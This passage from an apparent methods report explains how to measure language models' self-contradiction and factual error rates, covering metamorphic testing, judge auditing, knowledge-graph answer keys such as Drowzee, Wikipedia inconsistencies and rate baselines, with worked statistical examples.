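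Much of the gain in consistency comes from the design, because an "unknown" commits the model to nothing and replacing a conflicting answer with one removes the conflict. A simpler version that did only this raised average set consistency to 0.84. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with that result. In one comparison, the simpler version made another 30% of DeepSeek-R1's sets consistent. Each of those sets needed at least one new "unknown", which should have raised the share by about six points, given about five questions per set, but it rose by only one point.

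Repair also leaves many wrong answers in place. After repair, 15% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were still wrong, but only 6% of its answer sets were inconsistent. If the sets are about equal in size, at least 60% of the remaining errors must be in sets that pass the solver's check.

The smallest repair can make a model's answers less accurate. Model C has three wrong answers, and correcting all three would make its answers consistent. Changing only Q5 and Q6 to no would also make them consistent, but Model C would then have the same answers as Model D, five of which are wrong.

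Salla and colleagues say that a solver checked all the benchmark's labels, but their account of the validation covers only 50 of the 390 cases, and the rest rely on agreement between three people. In a manual check, the translation into logic was correct about 92% of the time, so some verdicts will be wrong even though the solver makes no mistakes. For yes-or-no questions from a knowledge graph, the tester can avoid translation errors by writing the logic for each template once.

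### How often flagged contradictions are real

The best evidence on false alarms comes from the metamorphic-testing study by Cho and colleagues. They ran about 560,000 tests, applying 36 rules to three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2). The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying the relation between two things in a text.

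On average, the models broke a rule in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes, but it varied more between tasks, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for identifying relations. The tests also missed many errors. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the model broke no rule.

The researchers manually reviewed a sample of violations and judged about 60% to be genuine, but the sample size is unclear. The paper gives it as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results, where the share is 62%. Terragni's later column and the paper on LLMORPH both use 937. The design called for three violations from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and rule, for a maximum of 972. A sample of 967 fits this better, since two rules produced almost no violations and could easily have left the sample five short, while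 a shortfall of 35 is harder to explain. The difference hardly affects the result, because either sample gives a margin of error of roughly three points.

It would be a bigger mistake to multiply 18% by 62% and call the result the true failure rate, because the reviewers took the same number of violations from each combination, however many it had produced. Suppose one rule flags 800 of 1,000 tests and 25% of its flags are genuine, while another flags 20 of 1,000 and all are genuine. The average share of genuine flags is 62.5%, and multiplying this by the overall flag rate of 41% gives a failure rate of 25.6%. The true rate is 11%, or 220 genuine faults in 2,000 tests.

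The most common cause of false alarms was a rewritten question that changed the meaning too much or too little. One rule that added spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with a phrase that meant the same thing. In identifying relations, 24% occurred because more than one answer was right. For example, a model called Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one reply and his "successor" in another.

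The rule with the highest failure rate, 80%, was that swapping two things in an asymmetric relation should give the opposite relation. The paper lists this rule among the most effective, with few false alarms, but also suggests that valid alternative answers may have inflated its failure rate.

Repeating failed tests removes only some of the false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Tests that had found genuine faults failed all ten runs 21% of the time, compared with 46% for false alarms caused by a faulty rewrite, where the question has the wrong meaning in every run. False alarms caused by comparing the outputs failed much less consistently, so repetition helps somewhat with those.

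These figures don't transfer directly to questions about places or music. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and task, and the 15 earlier studies that Cho and colleagues compared had rates from 0% to 57%. A tester needs to measure the rate for their own questions and judge.

### Sorting the false alarms

Recording the cause of each false alarm tells the tester what to fix.

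| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent names | "UK" and "United Kingdom" | add the alias to the normalisation list |
| Different precision | "1871" and "May 1871" | ask for a set level of detail, or accept an answer that includes the other |
| Several correct values | "son" and "successor" | record that the relation allows more than one value |
| Hedged answers | "unknown" and "The passage doesn't say" | sort these replies into their own category before comparing |
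| Faulty paraphrases | "capital" and "apitpul" | remove the check from both the contradictions and the total |

Hedged answers can be difficult to classify. In an example from the LLMORPH paper, GPT-4o received a passage stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, along with a question about which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when LLMORPH added extra spaces. Cho and colleagues count this change as a real fault, arguing that "unknown" is correct because a cirque is a feature that forms glaciers, not one that glaciers form. But glaciers do carve cirques, so in a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o would have gone from not answering to answering correctly, and the tester would count the change separately from contradictions.

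### Auditing the judge

To measure a judge's errors, people have to review some of the pairs it passed as well as some that it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged pairs reveals false alarms but not missed contradictions. A practical procedure is:

1. For each model and each type of check, draw random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs.
2. Show two reviewers the questions without the answers, and ask whether the consistency check is valid.
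3. Show them the answers, but not the name of the model or the judge's verdict, and ask whether the answers conflict.
4. Report how often the reviewers agreed, and have a third person settle the rest.
5. Record the cause of each false alarm, and correct the rate.
6. If the results lead to changes in the judge, audit it again on new samples.

Separate samples for each model matter because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer. In the KonTest experiment, most of GPT-3.5's false alarms concerned Falcon, so a single correction for all four models would have been unfair.

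Let f be the share of pairs that the judge flags, p the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, and m the share of unflagged pairs that conflict. The corrected rate is

t = f × p + (1 − f) × m

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 pairs. Reviewers examine 100 of the flagged pairs and find 62 real contradictions, then examine 100 unflagged pairs and find three. The corrected contradiction rate is 0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 14.8%, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Multiplying 20% by 62% gives only 12.4%, which leaves out the contradictions that the judge missed.

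Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged pairs, since each one in the sample represents eight in the full test. Reviewing 300 of them instead of 100 would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points if the share of contradictions stayed the same.

The tester must also remove faulty questions from the total. If the reviewers find faulty paraphrases in 20 of the 100 flagged pairs and 4 of the 100 unflagged pairs, the valid share is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 92.8%. The corrected rate is then 14.8/92.8 = 15.9%.

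A tester may instead know a judge's error rates from an earlier set of labelled pairs. If the judge flags a share h of real contradictions and a share a of consistent pairs, the corrected rate is

t = (f − a) / (h − a)

This correction works well only for a good judge. GPT-4o's results on its own answers give h = 39.2% and a = 20.4%, so the divisor is 0.188. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate would shift the corrected rate by more than five points. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers, which is a reason to prefer a fresh sample.

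## Establishing which answers are true

A tester needs an answer key to decide which of two conflicting answers is wrong and to rank models by how often they are right. In the Colmar test, model D passed every check even though five of its seven answers were wrong, and only a key would expose a model like that.

The answer key doesn't have to cover every question. Each contradictory pair of yes-or-no answers contains exactly one error, so the tester only needs to look up facts for a sample of the pairs that agree. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 240 of 1,000 pairs. Those pairs contain 240 errors among 2,000 answers, or 12%. The tester looks up 200 of the other 760 pairs and finds that the model was wrong both times on 20 of them, or 10%, so about 0.76 × 10% = 7.6% of all pairs have two wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 12% + 7.6% = 19.6%, with a margin of about three points,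 and it takes 200 look-ups instead of 1,000.

### Where an answer key can come from

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | millions of facts, already in triples | missing and undated facts |
| Derivation from a graph | new questions and answers at almost no cost | one wrong fact or rule spoils many answers |
| Documents | context, such as dates and definitions | documents contradict each other |
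| Expert annotation | people can judge ambiguous and disputed cases | slow and expensive |
| Another model | fast, and covers almost any topic | may make the same errors as the model under test |

Annotation can be slow and expensive. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), 17 people with graduate degrees judged whether facts from Wikipedia contradicted anything else in it. They averaged 6.5 minutes per fact, even though a program had already collected the evidence for them. At that pace, an answer key for 7,200 questions would take 780 hours and cost at least $12,480 at the study's minimum rate of $16 an hour.

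Getting the true answers from a model is much cheaper than getting them from people, but GPT-3.5 correctly located only 60% of the 50 smallest places in KonTest, and several models can agree on the same wrong answer. For large tests, it is usually most practical to derive the answer key from a knowledge graph and have people check a sample of it.

### Drowzee, a key derived by rules

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, describe a tool that works this way. They collected facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata in nine subject areas, from geography to mathematics, which gave them 54,483 entities and 1,647,206 triples.

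Drowzee loads samples of these facts into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. It uses five types of rule: negation, symmetry, inversion, transitivity and composition. For example, if two people each took part in the First World War, it follows by composition that they took part in the same war.

Drowzee then puts each derived fact into a sentence template. Some templates reverse the meaning, as in "It is impossible for … Am I right?", so the correct answer changes from yes to no. These reversed questions are the negative controls that KonTest lacked. A language model also corrects the grammar, which adds a small risk of changing the meaning.

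A false triple in the database would produce a wrong answer key even if the rules are valid. To illustrate negation, the paper starts with the triple that the novelist Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature and concludes that "Murakami did not win" is false. But Bob Dylan won that prize, and the paper's introduction uses the claim about Murakami as an example of a model's error. This may be only a slip in the illustration.

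### What Drowzee counts as an error

Li and colleagues put 7,200 questions to six models from 2023. They asked each model to answer yes, no or "I don't know" and then list the facts it had used. Drowzee extracts triples from that list, joins them into a graph and compares it with a reference graph of the facts behind the question. It compares the nodes, which are the people and things, separately from the edges, which are the relations. In each case the overlap is

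J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set in the reply and B is the set in the reference. Synonyms count as matches. If either overlap is below 0.8, the reply counts as an error.

GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, 24.7%, and GPT-3.5 had 42.1%. The larger Llama 2 model and Mixtral 8x7B fell between them. The two smallest models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, did worse than GPT-3.5, with error rates as high as 59.8%. Much stronger models have since replaced all six.

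Drowzee checks the explanation as well as the yes-or-no answer, so these rates include replies with a correct answer but a faulty explanation. For example, one question was whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes, since both served in the First World War. But its explanation also said that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya. Drowzee reasonably counted this reply as an error, whereas KonTest would have passed it.

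The overlap formula can also penalise a good explanation. Suppose the reference contains only three nodes: Karbyshev, Bernacchi and the First World War. A reply that correctly adds that Karbyshev also served in the Second World War has four nodes, so its overlap is 3/4 = 0.75 and it fails. Some of the measured errors could therefore be accurate replies that contain more than the reference.

### The 99.6% reliability figure

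Li and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by examining 270 replies, 30 from each subject area. At that threshold, Drowzee classified all 270 correctly, and the researchers estimated that 99.6% of the errors it flags are real. The estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that the next trial will succeed after s successes in n trials:

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = 271/272 = 99.6%

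The rule initially assumes that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Any method with a perfect record on 270 cases would get the same 99.6%, so the number mostly reflects the sample size. A more cautious reading is that, after no mistakes in 270 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.1%, with 95% confidence.

The 1.1% limit is probably too low, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same replies. It also covers only the replies that Drowzee flags. If Drowzee flagged 108 of the 270, the upper limit would be 2.7%. A second comparison, on 100 manually verified cases, also gave a perfect score, but the paper doesn't say whether those cases were new.

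None of this would close the gap between 24.7% and 59.8%. The bigger limitation is that the 99.6% applies to the scoring of replies and doesn't measure what share of Drowzee's 7,200 reference answers are true.

### Counting refusals as correct

Drowzee counts "I don't know" as correct because the response accurately reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would therefore have an error rate of zero. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of the questions they attempt. If one attempts every question and the other attempts 60% of them, their error rates are 30% and 18%.

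The published rates count both refusals and right answers as normal responses, so readers can't recalculate them. This could matter more for the ranking than scoring mistakes, because models differ widely in how often they refuse.

A fairer approach is to reward a refusal only when the model could not have learned the answer. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) separates facts that models have seen from facts they haven't. One of its prompts includes four worked examples, two with answers to questions about seen facts and two with "unsure" as the right reply to questions about unseen facts. A tester can then count "unsure" as correct for unseen facts and as a gap in knowledge for seen ones.

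### Adding time to the key

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extended Drowzee to questions about when things happened. The new version gives each fact a start year and an end year, then builds questions from operators such as "at some point in this period" and "throughout this period".

Suppose an event lasts from year s to year e, and the question is about the period from m to n years after year t. The event occurs at some point in that period if

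s − n ≤ t ≤ e − m

and throughout it if

s − m ≤ t ≤ e − n

The Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901. For the period 30 to 50 years after 1800, or 1830 to 1850, the first condition is 1787 ≤ 1800 ≤ 1871, which is true, so the answer is yes. The second is 1807 ≤ 1800 ≤ 1851, which is false, so the era didn't cover the whole period.

The researchers generated 1,800 questions of this kind and tested nine models, adding GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to the original six. Error rates ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%. Some models gave the correct dates but still reached the wrong conclusion. For example, Claude 3.5 said the cartoon *Ben 10* aired from 2005 to 2008, then answered that it had aired between 2001 and 2003.

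On the original type of question, the nine models' rates ran from 24.7% to 59.8%. The two sets of questions cover different facts, so this doesn't show that questions about time are easier. The wording of the time questions is also strange. One template uses the phrase "globally happen within the time frame", and the operators behind such phrases had some of the highest error rates. Some models may have misunderstood the question rather than the dates.

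Drowzee can also misdate facts because it takes the start and end years from the subject or the object, not from the relation between them. This works for "Colmar was in the German Empire", because the empire existed from 1871 to 1918 and held Colmar for almost exactly that time. It fails for "Colmar was in Germany", because the years when Colmar and Germany existed don't show when Colmar was part of Germany.

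### Colmar in 1900 and now

The correct answer to "Is Colmar in Germany?" is no today but was yes in 1900. An answer key therefore needs to record the fact as (Colmar, located in, Germany, 1871–1918), and the question needs to give the year.

Without dates, the transitivity rule can derive something false from true facts. Colmar was in Alsace-Lorraine, and Alsace-Lorraine was in Germany. If the graph also places Colmar in Haut-Rhin and Haut-Rhin in France, the rule puts Colmar in both countries at once. A model that correctly answers no to "Is Colmar in Germany?" would then be wrong according to the key. The safe rule keeps only the time that both links share:

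r(a, b, I) ∧ r(b, c, J) → r(a, c, I ∩ J)

where I and J are periods, I ∩ J is their overlap, and the rule derives nothing if there is no overlap.

Adding a date to a question doesn't always give it a single true answer. Germany governed Colmar again from 1940 to 1945, but no treaty transferred the city. The answer to "Was Colmar in Germany in 1942?" depends on whether the question is about control or legal ownership, so it's better to leave the question out of a yes-or-no test.

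### Missing, outdated and multiple answers

*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares answers from Wikipedia tables with those from Wikidata. Its examples show how two reasonable sources can give different answer keys.

| Question | Wikipedia table | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the TV series *Decoupled*? | Hardik Mehta | no answer |
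| Who was fastest in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics? | Justin Gatlin, 9.82 seconds | Usain Bolt, 9.87 seconds |
| When is the season finale of *Designated Survivor*? | 16 May 2018 | 7 June 2019 |
| When did *Chariots of Fire* come out? | 1981 | six dates in 1981 and 1982 |
| What is the elevation of Dakar? | 22 m | 10 m |

Wikidata contains both *Decoupled* and Hardik Mehta but no link between them. The Olympic answer is wrong because of a similar gap in Wikidata, which records that a run was in a semi-final but not which semi-final.

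The negation rule in the temporal version of Drowzee, as Li, Song and colleagues write it, treats a relation as false whenever the database lacks it, so a missing link can make a true relation count as false. The rule in the 2024 paper is safer because it starts from a fact in the database and infers only that the opposite is false.

The two dates for *Designated Survivor* belong to different seasons, so the table's answer was right until the third season ended. The film has several release dates because it opened at different times in different countries. Dakar's two elevations may come from different spots in the city, in which case both are right. The tester can accept several values in the answer key or make the question more specific, but only after noticing the problem.

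Wei and colleagues use a program to translate each question into a database query. A faulty translation can return the wrong answer from a correct graph, so some disagreements come from the translation rather than the facts.

### Rules that don't hold

Whether a rule is valid for a relation depends on the relation's meaning, not its grammar. Li, Song and colleagues group relations by whether their names are nouns or verbs, and write that symmetry and transitivity can apply to the nouns. One of their nouns is "place of birth", but applying symmetry to (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu) would make Obama the birthplace of Honolulu. They assume that someone has already chosen the right rule for each relation, so Drowzee may never have generated such a question, but a tester who copied their grouping could.

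Derivation also compounds errors in the starting facts. If 97% of triples are right and the errors are independent, a chain of two triples is entirely right 94% of the time, and a chain of three 91% of the time. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that transitive questions exposed the most errors. This could be partly because answers derived from several facts are more likely to be wrong, although reasoning over several facts is also harder for a model.

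### Was GPT-3.5 wrong about Kinawley?

Rajan and colleagues count GPT-3.5 as wrong for answering "no" when asked whether Kinawley is in Ireland. Their answer key is open to doubt, both because "Ireland" can mean the island or the state and because of the geography of Ulster.

KonTest took its places from a list of ten rich countries, so "Ireland" at the top of this chain is presumably the state. Only three of Ulster's nine counties, Cavan, Donegal and Monaghan, belong to that state. The village of Kinawley is in Fermanagh, one of the other six, so on this reading GPT-3.5 was right to answer "no", although the expected answer was "yes". The mistake was to accept without qualification that Ulster is in Ireland.

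"Is in" is transitive when each place is entirely inside the next, but this fails when one of them crosses a border. Let W(a, b) mean that a is wholly in b, and P(a, b) that at least part of a is in b. Then

W(a, b) ∧ W(b, c) → W(a, c)

P(a, b) ∧ W(b, c) → P(a, c)

but W(a, b) ∧ P(b, c) tells us nothing about whether a is in c. That last combination describes Kinawley, Ulster and the Irish state.

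A faulty link like this affects only some of KonTest's results. "Is Kinawley in Ireland?" and "Does Ireland contain Kinawley?" should still get the same answer, so the comparison of wordings remains valid as long as "Ireland" means the same in both. The chain check and the knowledge gap are less reliable. A model that correctly denied both statements would be counted as not knowing a fact. One faulty chain in 50 would barely change the totals, but the tester would have to check the others to know there's only one.

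### Names with more than one meaning

Ambiguous names cause problems in many cases besides Ireland. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested models on 49 names that can refer to different types of thing. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, but as little as 75% of the time when the prompt didn't specify the type.

*To Know or Not To Know?* used pairs of prompts, such as "Provide the founding year for" a name and "Provide the founding year for the company" of that name. Other pairs asked for the speed of an animal or the colour of a fruit. In most of these cases, the property asked about shows which meaning is intended, so a model that gets a company's founding year wrong because it interpreted the name as a fruit has made a mistake. But nothing in "Is Georgia in the United States?" indicates whether Georgia is the state or the country,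 so an answer key that accepts only one answer is wrong.

The researchers also asked the models to confirm facts they had retrieved earlier, and told them to say no if they couldn't answer. A "no" could therefore mean either denial or uncertainty, so a model that gave a correct year and later became unsure would seem to contradict itself.

Name confusion also affects programs that look for evidence. Semnani and colleagues cite Jonathan Browning, born in 1859, a half-brother of the American gun designer John Browning. Wikipedia has an article on another Jonathan Browning, born in 1805, who was their father. A program that treats the two men as one finds a contradiction that doesn't exist. Wikidata gives each entity its own identifier, so the answer key can distinguish people who share a name, but question writers still have to specify which person they mean.

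### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Documents can supply details that a graph lacks, but they can also contain contradictions. Wikipedia's table for the Duke of Châtellerault, a French title, gave its creation date as 1492, while the article's text gave 1515. The first duke was born in 1492. A tester who built an answer key from the table would mark the correct date as wrong.

To measure how common this is, Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for evidence against a given statement and passes likely contradictions to a person. They randomly sampled 700 atomic facts from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. An atomic fact is a short statement that contains one piece of information and makes sense on its own. CLAIRE flagged 44 of these facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sampled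 facts, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

The true rate of contradiction is probably higher than 3.3%, because CLAIRE can miss conflicts. This rate doesn't measure how many facts are false, because when two facts conflict, one of them may be right, and sometimes both are defensible under different definitions.

The same problem appears in datasets that researchers use as answer keys. The study found contradictions for 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, and for 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset.

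The researchers also collected 331 contradictions from important Wikipedia articles. More than half involved numbers, and in 23% of all the contradictions, the numbers, often years, differed by one. Only 1.2% concerned locations. This is mildly reassuring for tests built on "is in", though it may partly reflect how few of the statements were about location.

Rates by subject, which range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, are harder to interpret because they include flags that nobody had confirmed. Nine of the ten subjects also have rates above 9%, which is hard to reconcile with the main sample, where CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the 700 facts.

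Software can't yet clean up the sources on its own. On a test set of 478 facts, CLAIRE with GPT-4o was right 69.3% of the time, while calling every fact consistent would have been right 59% of the time. CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant, helping eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 64.7% more contradictions per hour than they found without it.

Annotators also need rules for borderline cases. One source may give a population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, which is a contradiction if the numbers are exact but not if the second is rounded. Semnani and colleagues gave their annotators written guidelines for such cases.

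### How key errors change a model's score

A wrong key marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. Let e be a model's true error rate on yes-or-no questions and k the share of the key that is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

m = e(1 − k) + (1 − e)k

With k = 3%, a model that is wrong 40% of the time has a measured error rate of 40.6%, so errors in the key hardly affect the result. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has a measured error rate of 7.7%, and 37% of its apparent errors are errors in the key. A perfect model would still appear wrong 3% of the time. A key that was good enough for the models of 2023 may therefore be too inaccurate to compare much better ones.

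The tester can reverse the calculation to estimate the true rate:

e = (m − k) / (1 − 2k)

Checking answers against a key relies on the key's errors being independent of the models' errors, which is doubtful when the key comes from Wikipedia. Models also train on Wikipedia, so they may have learned the same mistakes, and their wrong answers would then be scored as correct.

### Building and checking the key

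A tester can reduce these problems by checking the key before any model sees the questions:

1. Date each fact. Record when the link itself began and ended, put the year in the question if the answer has changed, and save a copy of the graph.
2. Identify each entity. Store its identifier and add a description to any name that could mean something else, as in "Kinawley, the village in County Fermanagh".
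3. Find a second source for each starting fact, preferably one that didn't copy from the first. Wikipedia and Wikidata may share errors, so an official register of places is a better check on either. If the sources conflict, accept both values, make the question more specific or drop it.
4. Draw a random sample of derived facts for each rule, with extra cases from long chains. Have two people check them without seeing any model's answers. Reviewing only the questions that models got "wrong" would miss the errors in the key that work in a model's favour.
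5. Publish the key's error rate, the size of the sample and the corrections. If reviewers find six errors in a random sample of 300, the estimate is 2%, with a likely range of about 1% to 4%. Two models whose scores differ by one point are then too close for this key to separate with any confidence, unless people check the questions on which the two models differ.

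## Calculating and comparing inconsistency rates

An inconsistency rate is the number of contradictions found divided by the number of opportunities for a contradiction. A tester can count both in several ways, and the choice can change which model looks best, even on the seven questions about Colmar.

### Four ways to count

- Per check: broken checks / valid checks.
- Per pair: pairs of questions with conflicting answers / pairs that a rule connects.
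- Per set: question sets with at least one broken check / all question sets.
- Conditional: broken checks / checks whose premises the model affirmed.

The conditional rate is for "if … then" rules such as transitivity, and it leaves out cases where a model passes automatically. For example, a model that denies that Colmar is in Haut-Rhin passes whatever it answers about France.

Four of the six Colmar checks connect two questions, and the other two are chains. The table gives each model's results and includes the conditional rate only for the chains.

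| Model | Right answers | Per check | Per pair | Per set | Conditional (chains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/7 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/1 | 0/2 |
| B | 6/7 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| C | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/4 | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| D | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/4 | 0/1 | none apply |

Model D is the most consistent and the least accurate. Model C's contradictions each involve three answers, so it has a perfect pairwise score but the worst conditional rate. Model D has no conditional rate because it never affirmed both steps of a chain.

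Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, recommend reporting the per-set and conditional rates together. They tested BERT, a 2018 Google language model, after training it to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. BERT broke this rule on 18.1% of 100,000 pairs, and on 59.6% of the pairs where it found a contradiction in at least one order. On chains of three sentences, the per-set rate was 4.5% and the conditional rate was 14.8%. The rates differ so much because the rules applied to only about 30% of the examples in each case.

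A model can lower its per-set rate by rarely affirming a premise. The conditional rate prevents this, but it doesn't show how often the rule applied. Papers that use the same name for a rate can count different units. Li and colleagues count an example once even if the model breaks several of its rules, while *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) counts each broken rule separately.

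Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, similarly point out that a model can't contradict itself if it avoids committing to an answer. They therefore add a commitment score, the sum of the probabilities a model gives to a statement and to its negation. In a yes-or-no test, reporting how many checks had their premises affirmed is enough. For the chains, that number is two out of two for model C and zero for model D.

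### What independent errors would produce

Any model that makes mistakes will contradict itself sometimes, so a raw inconsistency rate needs a baseline. Suppose every question is about a true fact, and a model answers each one correctly with probability p, regardless of its other answers. It will contradict itself on two equivalent questions with probability 2p(1 − p). The table compares this baseline with those for a chain of three facts and a set of four questions.

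| Chance of a right answer | Equivalent pair conflicts, 2p(1 − p) | Chain breaks, p²(1 − p) | Chain breaks if premises affirmed, 1 − p | All four answers right, p⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 8.1% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.9% | 90% | 0.01% |

The contradiction rate for pairs is 18% for both a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time. The unconditional rate for chains ranks these two models in the wrong order, making the bad model appear nine times as consistent as the good one. Of the three contradiction rates, only the conditional one ranks them correctly.

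*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests for broken chains of this kind with 3,200 groups of questions. Seven models affirmed the premises in separate queries but denied the conclusion 17% to 58% of the time, depending on the logical structure and the number of steps. If these rates cover only cases where the model affirmed all the premises, a model that got 83% of conclusions right, independently of its answers to the premises, would also fail 17% of the time.

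Models may affirm a fact more readily in one wording than in another, so p needs to be measured for each wording. The table does this for KonTest's two place templates, asked in separate conversations, using counts from Rajan and colleagues. The expected rate is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of facts that a model affirmed under the first and second templates. The table treats unusable replies as failures to affirm, which raises Falcon's actual rate from 19.7% to 29.6%.

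| Model | Affirmed, template 1 | Affirmed, template 2 | Expected conflicts | Actual conflicts | Actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 63.6% | 48.3% | 21.1% | 0.44 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.6% | 75.9% | 34.7% | 17.3% | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.1% | 52.7% | 48.0% | 35.0% | 0.73 |
| Falcon 7B | 95.9% | 68.4% | 33.1% | 29.6% | 0.89 |

Falcon's answers to the two templates contradicted each other almost as often as they would have if they had been unrelated. Its high share of yes answers kept the raw rate fairly low. GPT-3.5 had a higher raw rate than Gemini but a slightly lower rate relative to its own baseline, partly because it denied so many facts in both wordings. Subtracting the last column from 1 gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance.

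A tester can also measure a baseline directly. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested whether a model contradicts itself more when its instructions change between two related questions. He asked four models 120 pairs of questions under six configurations and compared the answers both within and across configurations. Changing the configuration roughly doubled the contradiction rate per check. Without the same-configuration results, a reader might have attributed all of the contradictions across configurations to the change.

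### All correct or merely compatible

Researchers use "consistent" for question sets in two senses. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* counts a family of five questions as consistent only if all five answers are correct. Salla and colleagues require only that the answers can all be true together, given the premises. Model D's answers about Colmar would fail the first test but pass the second.

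*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Its family consistency was 86.6% both times, with 47 of the 350 families failing, but the types of questions it failed on changed. With reasoning off, 25 of the failures came from questions with stacked negations. With reasoning set to high, only three did, and 40 came from questions about "all" and "some".

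In those 40 families, every wrong answer was "Cannot be determined". Salla and colleagues' scoring treats "unknown" as making no claim, so none of the 40 would count as inconsistent. Under that scoring, at most seven families (2%) would fail with reasoning on. With reasoning off, four families failed only because of "Cannot be determined", so up to 43 (12%) would still fail. The two settings tie when "Cannot be determined" counts as a failure, but they could differ greatly under Salla and colleagues' scoring.

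Requiring all the answers to be correct also lowers the score as the sets get larger. If each answer is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all k answers in a set are correct with probability pᵏ. This largely explains the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's 98.9% accuracy and 60.3% family consistency with reasoning off. The 98.9% covers only the original wording, while accuracy across all five wordings was about 90.5%, and 0.905⁵ is about 61%. The model does contradict itself, often answering the original question correctly and a rewording incorrectly. But it fails about as many sets as its average accuracy would predict, and the failures come mostly from two kinds of rewording.

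### ConsistencyBench

The same calculation is useful for the results in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a paper on the ICLR 2026 conference site that introduces a benchmark called ConsistencyBench. The benchmark has 493 sets of logically connected questions, 1,904 questions in all. They cover formal and commonsense reasoning, so the results don't measure factual recall alone. The best of the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, was GPT-4.1. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

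The paper's abstract doesn't define set-level consistency. If it means that every answer in a set is correct, independent errors at GPT-4.1's 83% accuracy would predict a score of about 49%, because the average set has 3.86 questions and 0.83^3.86 = 0.487. GPT-4.1's score of 46.7% is within the margin of error of that prediction, which is about 4.4 points for 493 sets. The 36-point gap between its accuracy and its consistency would then mostly reflect the requirement to answer every question in a set correctly.

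If the term means only that the answers are compatible, the result is worse for the model. Answers that are all correct are compatible, and so are some sets that include wrong answers, so the score would be above 49% if errors were independent. A score of 46.7% would then suggest that GPT-4.1's mistakes are spread across more sets than they would be by chance, for example because it fails one difficult wording in each.

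The gaps for the other models reach 57 points, but independent errors in sets of this average size can produce a gap of at most about 46 points, whatever the model's accuracy. So at least one model's errors must be spread more widely across the sets than independent errors would be, unless the two scores come from different samples or weightings.

The researchers also propose a method that detects and repairs contradictions while the model is answering. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8 points on average. For a model that starts at 83% accuracy, that accuracy gain would by itself raise the predicted score for sets by 6.7 points. The effect would be smaller for less accurate models, so the method may also improve consistency beyond correcting individual answers, but the two averages don't establish this.

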